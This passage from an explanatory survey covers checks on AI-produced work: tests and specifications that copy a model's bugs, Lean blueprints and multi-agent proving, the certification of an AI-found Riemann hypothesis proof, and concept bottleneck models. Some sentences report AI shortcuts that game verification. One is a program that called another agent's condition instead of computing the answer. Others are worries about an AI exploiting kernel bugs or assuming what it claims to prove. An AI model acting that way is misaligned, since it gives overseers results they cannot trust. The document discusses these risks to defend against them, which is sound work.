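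Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Clover can't detect an edge case that all three artefacts miss. They expected this to be rare and had not seen it in their experiments. However, each of their faulty versions left at least one artefact correct, so the experiments could not measure how often it happens.

### When the artefacts share a mistake

Suppose a model misreads one request in five. If it wrote the code and the tests from two independent readings, both would be wrong in only one case in 25. If it based the tests on the reading in the code, both would be wrong in one case in five, and the tests would pass the misread code every time. Real systems fall between these two rates, because an ambiguous phrase can mislead the same model twice, even in separate conversations.

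*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how seeing faulty code affects the tests a model writes. Five models wrote solutions to programming problems, and the researchers kept faulty ones that failed no more than half of the reference tests. Each model then wrote its own tests. These detected about 14% of the faults when the conversation already contained the faulty code, and about 25% when the model started afresh with only the task description.

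Adding the description made almost no difference when the model could already see the code. Asking it to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not bring those tests up to the level of tests written without the code either. Even tests written from a deliberately vague description did better than tests written with the code in view. It therefore helps to write the tests before the code, even when one model writes both. But tests written without seeing the code still missed three quarters of the faults, which the researchers had chosen to be hard to find.

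Formal specifications can copy mistakes in the same way. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, had three models write specifications from a written requirement and a program, without saying whether the program was correct. The researchers' tests classified the specification as matching the requirement for only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, 33 faulty programs passed verification. The specification had copied the bug in 27 cases and was too weak to expose it in the other six.

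Passing was still evidence that a program was correct, since GPT-5.5's specifications verified 25% of the correct programs and under 4% of the faulty ones. Failing was much weaker evidence of a fault, because three quarters of the correct programs failed too. The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, so current systems may do better in ordinary use.

*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) shows how easily two agents can agree if they start from the same material. One agent turned the eligibility rules for a clinical trial into a formal condition, and another wrote a program to apply them. The program passed verification on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents when both agents received the same ready-made list of facts, but two copies of the same model agreed on only 59.3% of documents when each read the original text on its own.

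Part of that drop was deliberate, since one copy was told to read the text literally and the other to infer what the doctors meant. Maji also had no answer key, so the study does not show how often the agreed readings were right. In one case with a different pair of models, the verifier accepted a program that called the other agent's condition instead of working out the answer itself, and only an inspection of the code revealed this.

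### Checks from outside the loop

The best-supported remedy is to add test cases whose expected answers do not come from the code. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), two models wrote conditions that allowed Dafny to verify 98.2% of 110 programs. Tests supplied with the programs exposed all the defective specifications, including some whose code had already passed verification. Adding examples that were supposed to fail helped in a few cases.

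Running test cases can also be more reliable than having another model judge a specification. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a benchmark in which execution caught specification errors that a model judge had missed. Its own system recovers a specification from a finished coding conversation and accepts it if a model can rebuild equivalent code from it. This is a good test of whether the specification describes the code, but a specification that accurately describes a bug would also pass.

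People who understand the formal language can find errors by comparing a specification with the original description. One of the *AuXSpec* (2026) researchers did this for 300 problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The review found 12 of the 14 known specification errors, and attempts to prove theorems about the programs found five, with three errors found both ways. For nine of the errors, the researchers had already produced a valid proof about a specification that did not match the description. One expert reading 300 problems is a small sample. Most users can't read Lean, so a concrete case like 5, 5, 3 is more practical for them.

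Writing tests in a fresh conversation, before any code exists, takes little effort, and the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues directly supports it. This protects against tests that copy from the code, but not against a request that misleads the model both when it writes the tests and when it writes the code. Asking the person what should happen in a few concrete cases helps with that, as in the TiCoder study, if the system finds the right cases.

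The evidence for specifications shorter than the code is weaker. In principle, they make checking easier because a person has less to read. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) calls the strictest form of specification-first coding "spec-as-source", in which people treat the specification as the source and the code as its product. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) gives an example in which a language model wrote a 926-word specification for a coding agent, and Anthropic's Claude Code built the agent from it. The new agent then built another version of itself from the same text.

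The experiment shows that a specification of a few pages can be enough to produce a working program, at least one of a familiar kind. It did not test whether people find more mistakes in a short specification than in the code. A short specification can also leave out the decision that matters, as the three-step plan for the customer table did.

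## Mathematical proofs that people plan and computers check

The statement of a theorem is like a specification, and the proof is the work that has to meet it. A statement can fit on one line even when its proof runs to hundreds of pages. If a computer checks every step of the proof, people only have to check that the statement and the definitions it relies on mean what they should. They can then be sure that the theorem is true without understanding why.

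### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes it as the most popular of several such languages among mathematicians. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem double_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) :=
  ⟨n, rfl⟩
```

The text between the theorem's name and `:=` is the statement that n + n is even for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The second line is the proof. Lean's library defines an even number as one that equals r + r for some r, so the proof has to supply an r and show that the equation holds. Here it supplies n, and `rfl` marks the two sides as identical. If the second line supplied n + 1 instead of n, Lean would reject the proof.

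Longer proofs have too many steps for people to write them all out. Lean's elaborator expands shortcuts and automated searches into a fully detailed proof, and a much smaller part of Lean, the kernel, checks that proof against the rules of logic. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean accepts no proof until the kernel has checked it. If the elaborator makes a mistake, the kernel should catch it. The check is the same whether the proof came from a professor, a student or a language model.

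Contributors can leave a proof unfinished by writing `sorry` in its place:

```
theorem double_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) := by
  sorry
```

Lean accepts a theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof, though it gives a warning, and other proofs can already use the theorem. A team can therefore write out the whole structure of an argument first and fill in the proofs later, in any order. The main theorem counts as proved only when nothing it depends on contains a `sorry`. Mathematicians can also use `sorry` to state open problems, as a list from the American Institute of Mathematics does for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

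Most projects build on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, from more than 700 contributors. Anyone can cite a theorem from the library instead of proving it again.

Until recently, people had to translate proofs into a formal language by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how tightly spheres can be packed, took about 20 years of human work and came to some 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Because formal proofs now take much less effort to write, more of the human work lies in choosing what to prove and reading what the computer has accepted.

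### Proving one lemma at a time

A long proof is made of lemmas, smaller results that lead up to the main theorem. A blueprint is a graph of the definitions and lemmas in a planned formal proof. It shows which depend on which, and which lemmas already have proofs. The name comes from Patrick Massot's program leanblueprint, which draws the graph from a document in ordinary mathematical prose.

The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa project of 2023 made this way of working widely known. The conjecture concerns sets of equally long strings of 0s and 1s, added digit by digit without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose that adding every pair of strings in a set A gives at most K times as many different strings as A contains. The conjecture is that A can then be covered by shifted copies of a subgroup, which is a set with a very regular structure. The subgroup is no larger than A, and the number of copies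 needed grows no faster than a fixed power of K.

Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved the conjecture in November 2023. Tao then organised a Lean version of the proof around a blueprint, and volunteers finished it in about three weeks. One node in the blueprint's graph was a triangle inequality for a kind of distance between random variables. The distance from X to Y is never more than the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y. A contributor could prove this from the definition of the distance without knowing how the main proof used it.

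This works because the statements on the graph are fixed before anyone writes the proofs. A contributor who proves a lemma as stated knows that the proof will fit with everybody else's. The kernel checks each proof, so the organisers don't have to trust the contributor. But if the statement is wrong, the contributor may spend days on a proof that is impossible or useless.

In early blueprints, people kept the prose and the Lean code in separate files and recorded by hand which lemmas were finished and what each one depended on, so the graph could easily fall behind the code. *LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that removes most of this work. A contributor attaches a `@[blueprint]` tag and a prose description to a lemma in the Lean file. The tool follows the names used in the lemma's statement and proof to find its dependencies, looks for any remaining `sorry`,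 and updates the readable document.

When Zhu and colleagues converted several existing projects, they found mistakes in the handmade graphs, including missing arrows and a lemma that nothing used. In a project on the prime number theorem, which switched to LeanArchitect in January 2026, Tao noticed that the AI-generated proof of one lemma did not depend on any of the lemmas around it. The proof was valid, but the lemma's statement was wrong. People had prepared the surrounding lemmas because they expected to need them, so a proof that used none of them was a clue that the statement was not the one they intended.

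Zhu and colleagues also tried dividing a proof between two AI systems and a person. They used a multivariable version of Taylor's theorem, which approximates a function by a polynomial. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro wrote a blueprint with placeholders, and Aristotle, a commercial theorem prover, tried to fill them. After GPT-5 Pro revised the blueprint, Aristotle proved all but three of its nodes.

A person looked at the failures and found that some lemmas used the wrong kind of derivative. The function was only known to be smooth on an interval, and an ordinary derivative at an endpoint depends on values outside the interval. The person corrected the statements and finished the proof by hand. The graph had narrowed the search to three nodes, but asking GPT-5 Pro to refine the blueprint had not reliably fixed such faults, partly because the prover reported little more than which nodes it had failed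 to prove.

### Four agents and one blueprint

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, give most of this work to language models, including writing and repairing the blueprint. Their system takes a research paper and a separate file of the theorems to prove, and produces a complete Lean proof. The blueprint is a single Lean file in which every lemma has its prose statement and a prose proof next to the code. It is also the agents' only lasting record of the mathematics. Four kinds of agent work on it:

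| Agent | Task | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprinter | Breaks the paper's argument into lemmas and states them in Lean, with placeholders for proofs | The whole blueprint, at the start |
| Target-Reviewer | Checks that the main theorems are the intended ones | Nothing |
| Worker | Proves one lemma, or reports why it should not be proved yet | That lemma's prose and proof, and new helper lemmas just before it |
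| Refiner | Repairs faults that affect several lemmas | The affected part of the graph |

The work goes through these steps:

1. The Blueprinter writes the first blueprint. It tries to arrange the lemmas so that if one turns out to be wrong, few others will have to change.
2. The Target-Reviewer compares three versions of each main theorem: the one in the supplied file, the prose in the blueprint, and the Lean code. If they differ, the Refiner repairs the blueprint and the review starts again. No proving begins until the review finds no faults.
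3. Software picks out every unproved lemma whose dependencies already have proofs, and assigns each to its own Worker. The Workers run at the same time.
4. A Worker first asks whether its lemma is stated correctly and gives later lemmas what they need. Where it can, it also looks for a counterexample among small numbers and extreme cases. Only then does it try to write a proof, and it may not change the Lean statement to make the job easier.
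5. The Refiner deals with the problems that Workers have reported, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until every lemma has a proof.

Every change must also pass automatic checks. One of them compares the prose graph with the formal graph. Suppose the prose proof of lemma C cites lemmas A and B, but the Lean proof uses only A. The prose may be out of date, or C may have become easier to prove than its author intended, as in the case Tao noticed. Either way, the software rejects the change until the two graphs match. Another check rejects any lemma that no later result uses, because an unused lemma is often a sign that an agent has stopped following the paper.

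The comparison covers only citations, so the prose for lemma C could cite exactly the right lemmas and still describe C incorrectly. A language model has to detect that error. The Target-Reviewer is also a language model, the same one as the Blueprinter, so both might misinterpret a theorem in the same way, as agents did with program specifications. The supplied file reduces this risk because people choose the target statements and the agents cannot rewrite them.

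Zhang and colleagues tested LeanMarathon on two recent papers about problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In three runs it formalised all seven target theorems and proved 258 lemmas and theorems, with no placeholders left. Each run would have cost between $189 and $624 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.5, the model the agents used. Aristotle, working as a single agent, failed on both papers after tens of hours. Aristotle differs in its model as well as its method, so the comparison does not show how much of the success came from the blueprint.

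The third run gives clearer evidence that a blueprint is useful as a lasting record. It started from the second run's finished blueprint, reused all 59 nodes unchanged, and added 145 more to reach two more theorems.

The Workers also caught lemmas that were false as stated. One disproved an inequality by substituting values that reduced it to 1 ≤ 0. A fault in one of the target theorems was harder to see, because the faulty version was true and easier to prove than the real one.

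### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

The faulty target gave an upper limit for an infinite sum, and Lean handles infinite sums in a way that readers may not expect. Consider a smaller case:

```
theorem harmonic_small : (∑' n : ℕ, 1 / (n : ℝ)) ≤ 1
```

Lean will accept a proof of this statement, which most readers would take to mean that 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is at most 1. That is false, because the first two terms already add up to 1.5.

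Mathlib's infinite sum must return a number for every series, and it returns 0 when a series has no finite total. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so its "sum" in Lean is 0, which is at most 1. (The series here also has a term for n = 0, but Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0, so that term adds nothing.) The kernel is correct to accept the theorem, because it follows from Mathlib's definitions. The error is in how the reader interprets it.

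Similarly, the target theorem in LeanMarathon held even when the sum was infinite, until the agents required the sum to converge. Statement fidelity is whether a formal statement matches what people meant by the informal one. The kernel cannot check it, because what people meant exists only in prose or in their heads.

Some incorrect statements are likely to be caught when someone tries to prove them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. In words, the statement is that when n is at least 3, no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and can't be proved. It still compiles, because Lean only checks that a statement is well formed. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because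 it can still be proved.

Anyone who knows Lean and some mathematics can find the fault in those two lines. But in advanced mathematics, the statement may depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines outside Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The formal statement needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, all written by AI, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

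Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. If the definitions had left out one of the groups, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. But this argument only rules out mistakes that make the theorem false. A definition loose enough to cover groups it should not could make the theorem easier to prove.

Sometimes the Lean code does not contain the theorem a reader expects. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with a Lean proof could easily assume it did.

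Reusing Mathlib's definitions reduces these risks. Specialists have read them, and contributors have proved many theorems about them, so a wrong definition would probably have caused trouble already. The definitions also existed before the new proof, so nobody could have adjusted them, on purpose or by accident, to make the proof easier. Care is still needed, since `harmonic_small` uses only Mathlib's definitions.

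### The Riemann hypothesis

These questions became important in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, the function is given by

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians extend it to all complex numbers except 1. The places where it equals zero govern how the prime numbers are distributed. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

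On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. He published it as 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines in total, with no ordinary paper. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* estimates that this is more Lean than people have ever written by hand. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the Riemann zeta function.

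Before the checks were complete, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99 percent certain the proof was right. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he added that people have to make sure Lean "is proving the thing that you want it to be proving".

In this case that was fairly easy, because Mathlib already contained the statement. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the statement, which is short enough to read in a minute. It requires every complex number s where zeta is zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, to have real part 1/2. It also leaves out s = 1, because zeta has no true value there but Lean has to assign it one.

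The definition is correct only if `riemannZeta`, the library's version of the zeta function, is correct, and two theorems in Mathlib show that it is. The Mathlib change *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series* proved that `riemannZeta` equals the series above when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1. By a standard result in complex analysis, only one function has both properties. The same change added the statement of the Riemann hypothesis "just for fun". *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported the statement in a journal more than a year before the proof appeared, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had a part in writing it.

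A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. They worked through four questions that Buzzard's post had set out eight days before the release:

1. Is the statement correct? It is Mathlib's own, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained identical files of the detailed proof.
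3. Does the code prove that statement? In 17 million lines, a theorem with the right name could turn out to be about something else. Volunteers therefore wrote the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. They worked from an exported copy that contained only the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

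The independent checkers matter because kernels can have bugs. Breitner recalls that people found very few serious ones for years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a kernel bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen a model do this without being asked, but built a new checker called con-leche. It comes with a formal proof, which assumes ordinary set theory, that it can never accept a proof of something false. According to Sutherland, con-leche checked the exported proof in just over three minutes on a large computer. An older version neither accepted nor rejected the proof because it did not support one of the constructions in it.

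*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes separate checks, run at the University of Waterloo, which confirmed that the main theorems depend on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out one simple way of cheating, assuming the hypothesis somewhere in the code and then "proving" it.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. A separate 300,000-line edition is meant to be easier to read. Because the theorem statements were identical to the earlier ones, nobody had to examine their meaning again. The short version passed Rubinstein's checks the next day, including runs through six different kernels.

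### Why is it true?

Within a day of the release, mathematicians knew that the proof was valid and proved the right statement, but they did not know why the Riemann hypothesis is true. The proof was so long that even its discoverer could not explain all of it, and Alpöge said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge thought a printed version would be far too long for any human to check.

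Some mathematicians objected, including Brian Conrad of Stanford, who called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one does not fully understand. An incomplete proof by Alessandro Masullo, a former doctoral student of Conrad's, became public on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad found it credible and without major gaps, although Masullo said it was in no state to submit. Masullo could explain the ideas in his draft, but other mathematicians still had to work through it. Alpöge's proof was already certified, though nobody could yet explain it in full.

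How much this matters depends on what people want from a proof. Many results in number theory assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a certified proof of it would be enough to remove that assumption. Hales, writing a few weeks earlier, valued mathematics most for its consistency and its reliability as a support for science. A computer-checked proof serves that purpose very well.

Others value a famous problem largely for what people learn by solving it. In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution should need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's proof may well contain such ideas, but others can use them elsewhere only after someone has found and explained them. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certification by saying they looked forward to the work of finding and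 explaining these ideas, which Understanding AI expected to take months.

An AI system had earlier proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about the same zeros. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. One mathematician called the proof's implications "staggering".

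Rubinstein began a guide to the full hypothesis with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it was a 265-page draft in the style of traditional number theory. The draft derives the hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves from published results, and one main inequality, an upper limit for a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces this inequality to thirteen further claims in classical language. It proves none of them outright, so the human explanation is still incomplete, although the Lean code has no gaps.

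That draft resembles a blueprint written in reverse order. People usually write the prose first and use it to organise the formal proof, but Rubinstein started with a finished formal proof and is using the prose to help people understand it. Mathematicians can now work on the thirteen claims one at a time, much as the volunteers worked on single lemmas in 2023.

Zhang and colleagues hope people will eventually be able to translate formal proofs back into prose at several levels of detail, from a short overview to a full derivation. Their own system keeps prose next to every lemma from the start, which should make this translation easier. But no kernel checks the prose. Software can compare the lemmas an explanation cites with the ones the Lean proof uses, but a mathematician still has to read the explanation to judge whether it is right and explains the proof.

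## Human concepts as an editable layer inside a model

A concept bottleneck is a layer of human-named quantities through which a model's prediction must pass. It makes some of the numbers inside the model readable, whereas plans, specifications and proofs are texts outside the model that writes them. For example, a model that grades arthritis from X-rays might first have to estimate whether there is a bone spur. A doctor who disagrees with the estimate can correct it and get a new grade.

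### Correcting a concept

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first part, g, turns the input x into concept values c. The second part, f, turns those values into the prediction y:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

Suppose x is an X-ray of a knee and y is a severity score from 0 to 1. The concepts are bone spur (a growth on the edge of a bone) and joint narrowing (a loss of space between the bones). Each also runs from 0 to 1, and f is this illustrative formula:

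score = 0.6 × bone spur + 0.4 × joint narrowing

The model estimates 0.2 for the spur and 0.5 for the narrowing, so the score is 0.32. A radiologist sees an obvious spur and changes its value to 1.0, which raises the score to 0.80 without changing the pixels or the formula.

Training such a model usually requires people to label the concepts in each example as well as the right answer. Researchers had built models of this kind for faces and animals by 2009, but models without a concept layer soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with newer neural networks and applied it to two tasks. One was to grade arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using 36,369 examples and ten concepts. The other was to identify 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

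The concept layer did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. On the bird photographs, the best bottleneck model had an error rate of 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for a standard model. When the researchers moved the birds onto unfamiliar backgrounds, the standard model got 63% wrong and the bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong, because they relied less on the background.

Koh and colleagues then simulated an expert by replacing the model's concept values with the true ones. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird model also improved a lot, but only after corrections to several groups of related concepts. These results are optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake, as the researchers note for the bird model.

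### Which concepts to correct first

Few people would check all 112 concepts for one bird, so the order in which they check them matters. In the arthritis example, the narrowing value of 0.5 could be wrong by at most 0.5, which would change the score by 0.20. The spur value of 0.2 could be wrong by as much as 0.8, which would change the score by 0.48. The radiologist should therefore look for the spur first, unless the model is much less reliable on narrowing.

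Koh and colleagues corrected the X-ray concepts in a fixed order they worked out on separate data, but they corrected the bird concepts in random order, so many of those corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) limits how many concepts a person may correct per case, so the benefit depends on which concepts and which cases the person looks at.

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing which concept values to reduce when a model had misclassified an image. Reducing a value helped when the concept had contributed heavily to the wrong answer and was not in the image. Reducing the values of randomly chosen concepts barely changed the model's confidence. In an example from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model labelled a photograph "barbershop" largely because it had given a high value to "a sign that says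 barbershop", but there was no such sign. Setting that value to zero corrected the label.

The same paper simulated corrections on two whole test sets. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and from 76.5% to 83.2% on the birds. The corrections fixed 61% of the wrong bird predictions but changed 10% of the right ones.

### What people do with editable concepts

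Researchers choose what a simulated expert checks. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 705 real people on two tasks. One group decided whether emails were fraudulent, and the other told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model's answer was wrong for two of them. Participants received no AI help, the model's answer, the answer with six concepts, or the answer with six concepts they could edit.

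| Help from the AI | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Every kind of help improved accuracy on the emails, and no kind was significantly better than another. On the sparrows, only the two kinds that included concepts were significantly better than no help, and neither was significantly better than the answer alone.

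About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. The others mostly edited in the right places. On the sparrows, participants changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. Those who edited at least once averaged 86% on the sparrows, significantly better than people who saw only the answer. They may have been more careful, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because leaving out the people who never edited made no such difference on the emails.

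The kind of concept probably mattered too. Editing concepts did not make people more accurate on the emails, where deciding whether a message puts the reader under "time pressure" takes judgement. A sparrow's striped chest is easier to see, particularly since the researchers had picked photographs in which all six features were visible.

Correcting a model's concepts may not help, even when experts make the corrections. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose skin conditions from ten images. Seven of them made a total of 93 changes to the concepts, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. Participants who made edits were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who made none.

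The edits generally made the concept values more accurate, but not the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model did not weigh the concepts as the doctors did. Nearly half of the edits were experiments to see how the model would respond, rather than corrections. In a second study, 104 people played Blackjack with advice from a model, and those who edited concepts did not play significantly better.

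On images where the doctors made edits, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis 66% of the time, close to the model's accuracy of 70%. On the other images they agreed 82% of the time. Furby and colleagues take this as evidence that editing helped the doctors trust the model appropriately. But the doctors may have been more likely to edit when they already disagreed with the model.

### When a concept carries more than its name

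A correct edit can even make the prediction worse. Suppose that arthritis severity also depends on cysts in the bone, which are not on the list of concepts. If the developer trains g and f together, training favours any concept values that improve the final score. The model may then learn to record the cyst in the spur value:

| Spur? | Cyst? | Spur value |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.0 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 |
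| Yes | No | 0.6 |
| Yes | Yes | 1.0 |

Anyone who reads values above 0.5 as "spur" and values below it as "no spur" will find the layer perfectly accurate. A knee with a cyst, no spur and a narrowing value of 0.5 gets a score of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.44, which is almost exactly right if the true severity is 0.45. The radiologist sees that there is no spur and changes the spur value from 0.4 to 0, and the score falls to 0.20. The edit was correct, but it erased the only record of the cyst. Similarly, changing the courier in the postage plan was correct but made the total wrong, because a later step relied on the old kind of price.

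Researchers call it leakage when a concept value carries information beyond its name and f uses that information. The layer still looks readable, but part of what passes through it is hidden. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that had to label people as male or female encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

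Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained two models to classify pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes. Both had perfect accuracy, to three decimal places, on the concepts and the answers. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concept values with the true ones, one model stayed as accurate as it could be, but the other fell 67 percentage points below that level because f relied on the precise predicted values, not just on whether each concept was present.

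Researchers have several tests for leakage:

- Correct every concept. If accuracy falls, there is leakage. If it rises, there may still be some.
- Compare the model with the best possible prediction from the true concept values. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts any extra accuracy as leakage, unless the model has a separate channel for other information.
- Try to predict the answer from concepts that should be irrelevant to it. If the model's values for those concepts work better than the true ones, they contain something extra.
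- Measure how much each concept value reveals about the answer.

Parisini and colleagues propose a score for the last test:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ is the model's value for a concept, c is the true value and y is the right answer. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much of that uncertainty a value removes. If knowing whether there is a spur removes 30% of the uncertainty about severity, and the model's spur value removes 50%, the score is 0.2. Across eight data sets, models with higher scores tended to do worse when the researchers corrected their concepts.

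One cause of leakage is an incomplete list of concepts. When Parisini and colleagues removed many of the concepts from the training data, leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons. Leakage also increased when training put too little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, when f was too simple for the task, and when the concept values could hold more detail than the concepts needed.

### Preventing harmful corrections

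The most direct remedy is to force every concept value to be 0 or 1 and to train f separately on the true values. In the arthritis example, 0.4 would become 0 before it reached f, so it could not carry hidden information about the cyst. But the cyst would then have no effect on the score. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such strict models start out much less accurate than its own, which are trained with a penalty on extra information in the concept values. It also reports that the strict models improve more slowly when a person corrects only a few concepts. In simulations, the penalised models became more accurate with each group of concepts that the researchers corrected.

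Parisini and colleagues recommend checking the list of concepts before building anything. If no version of f can predict the answer well from the true concept values, the list is incomplete. The developer should then add concepts or accept that the task does not suit this approach.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that this is too strict. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model recognising reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless it gets that information some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such leakage benign if the model remains accurate and responds properly to corrections. To encourage this, developers can also train the model to give the right answer when all its concept values are correct.

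But people rarely correct all the concepts. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied partial correction in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They trained bird models with 50 named concepts and a separate channel for unnamed information, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With ordinary training, the models' predictions were worse on average after all 50 corrections than before the first. Training for the fully corrected case fixed this, but in 91% of the orders the predictions were still worse at some point than at the start.

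Partial corrections can do harm even without leakage. Suppose a model mistakes a duck for an eagle and gives high values to "hooked beak" and "talons". If a person corrects only the beak, f receives values that describe a bird with a duck's bill and an eagle's talons, a combination that never appeared in training.

Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training whenever correcting one more concept makes the prediction worse:

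penalty = max(0, error after the correction − error before it)

With this penalty added, the share of correction orders that raised the error at some point fell from 91% to 51%, and the largest rise in error fell by 93% on average. The models identified the birds about as accurately as before, at 78%. Even a tiny rise in error counted, so the remaining 51% matters less than it seems. The corrections were also chosen at random, whereas a person would choose them for a reason.

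### The price of a readable layer

An incomplete list of concepts limits the accuracy of a strict model. In tests by Parisini and colleagues, f could identify nearly every bird from the full list of true concept values, but only 84% from the reduced list. Even an expert who corrected every remaining concept could not raise a strict model's accuracy above 84%.

One way round it is to represent each concept with a long list of numbers instead of a single value. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this tends to increase leakage and may leave the model less interpretable than a simple bottleneck. Earlier research on these models supports this. Removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left their accuracy essentially the same, so most of that accuracy cannot have depended on the named concepts.

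Putting unnamed information in a separate channel is more transparent, because nobody will mistake it for the spur value. But Koh and colleagues point out that the channel may also carry information about the spur, so a person who corrects the spur value might not remove the spur's whole effect.

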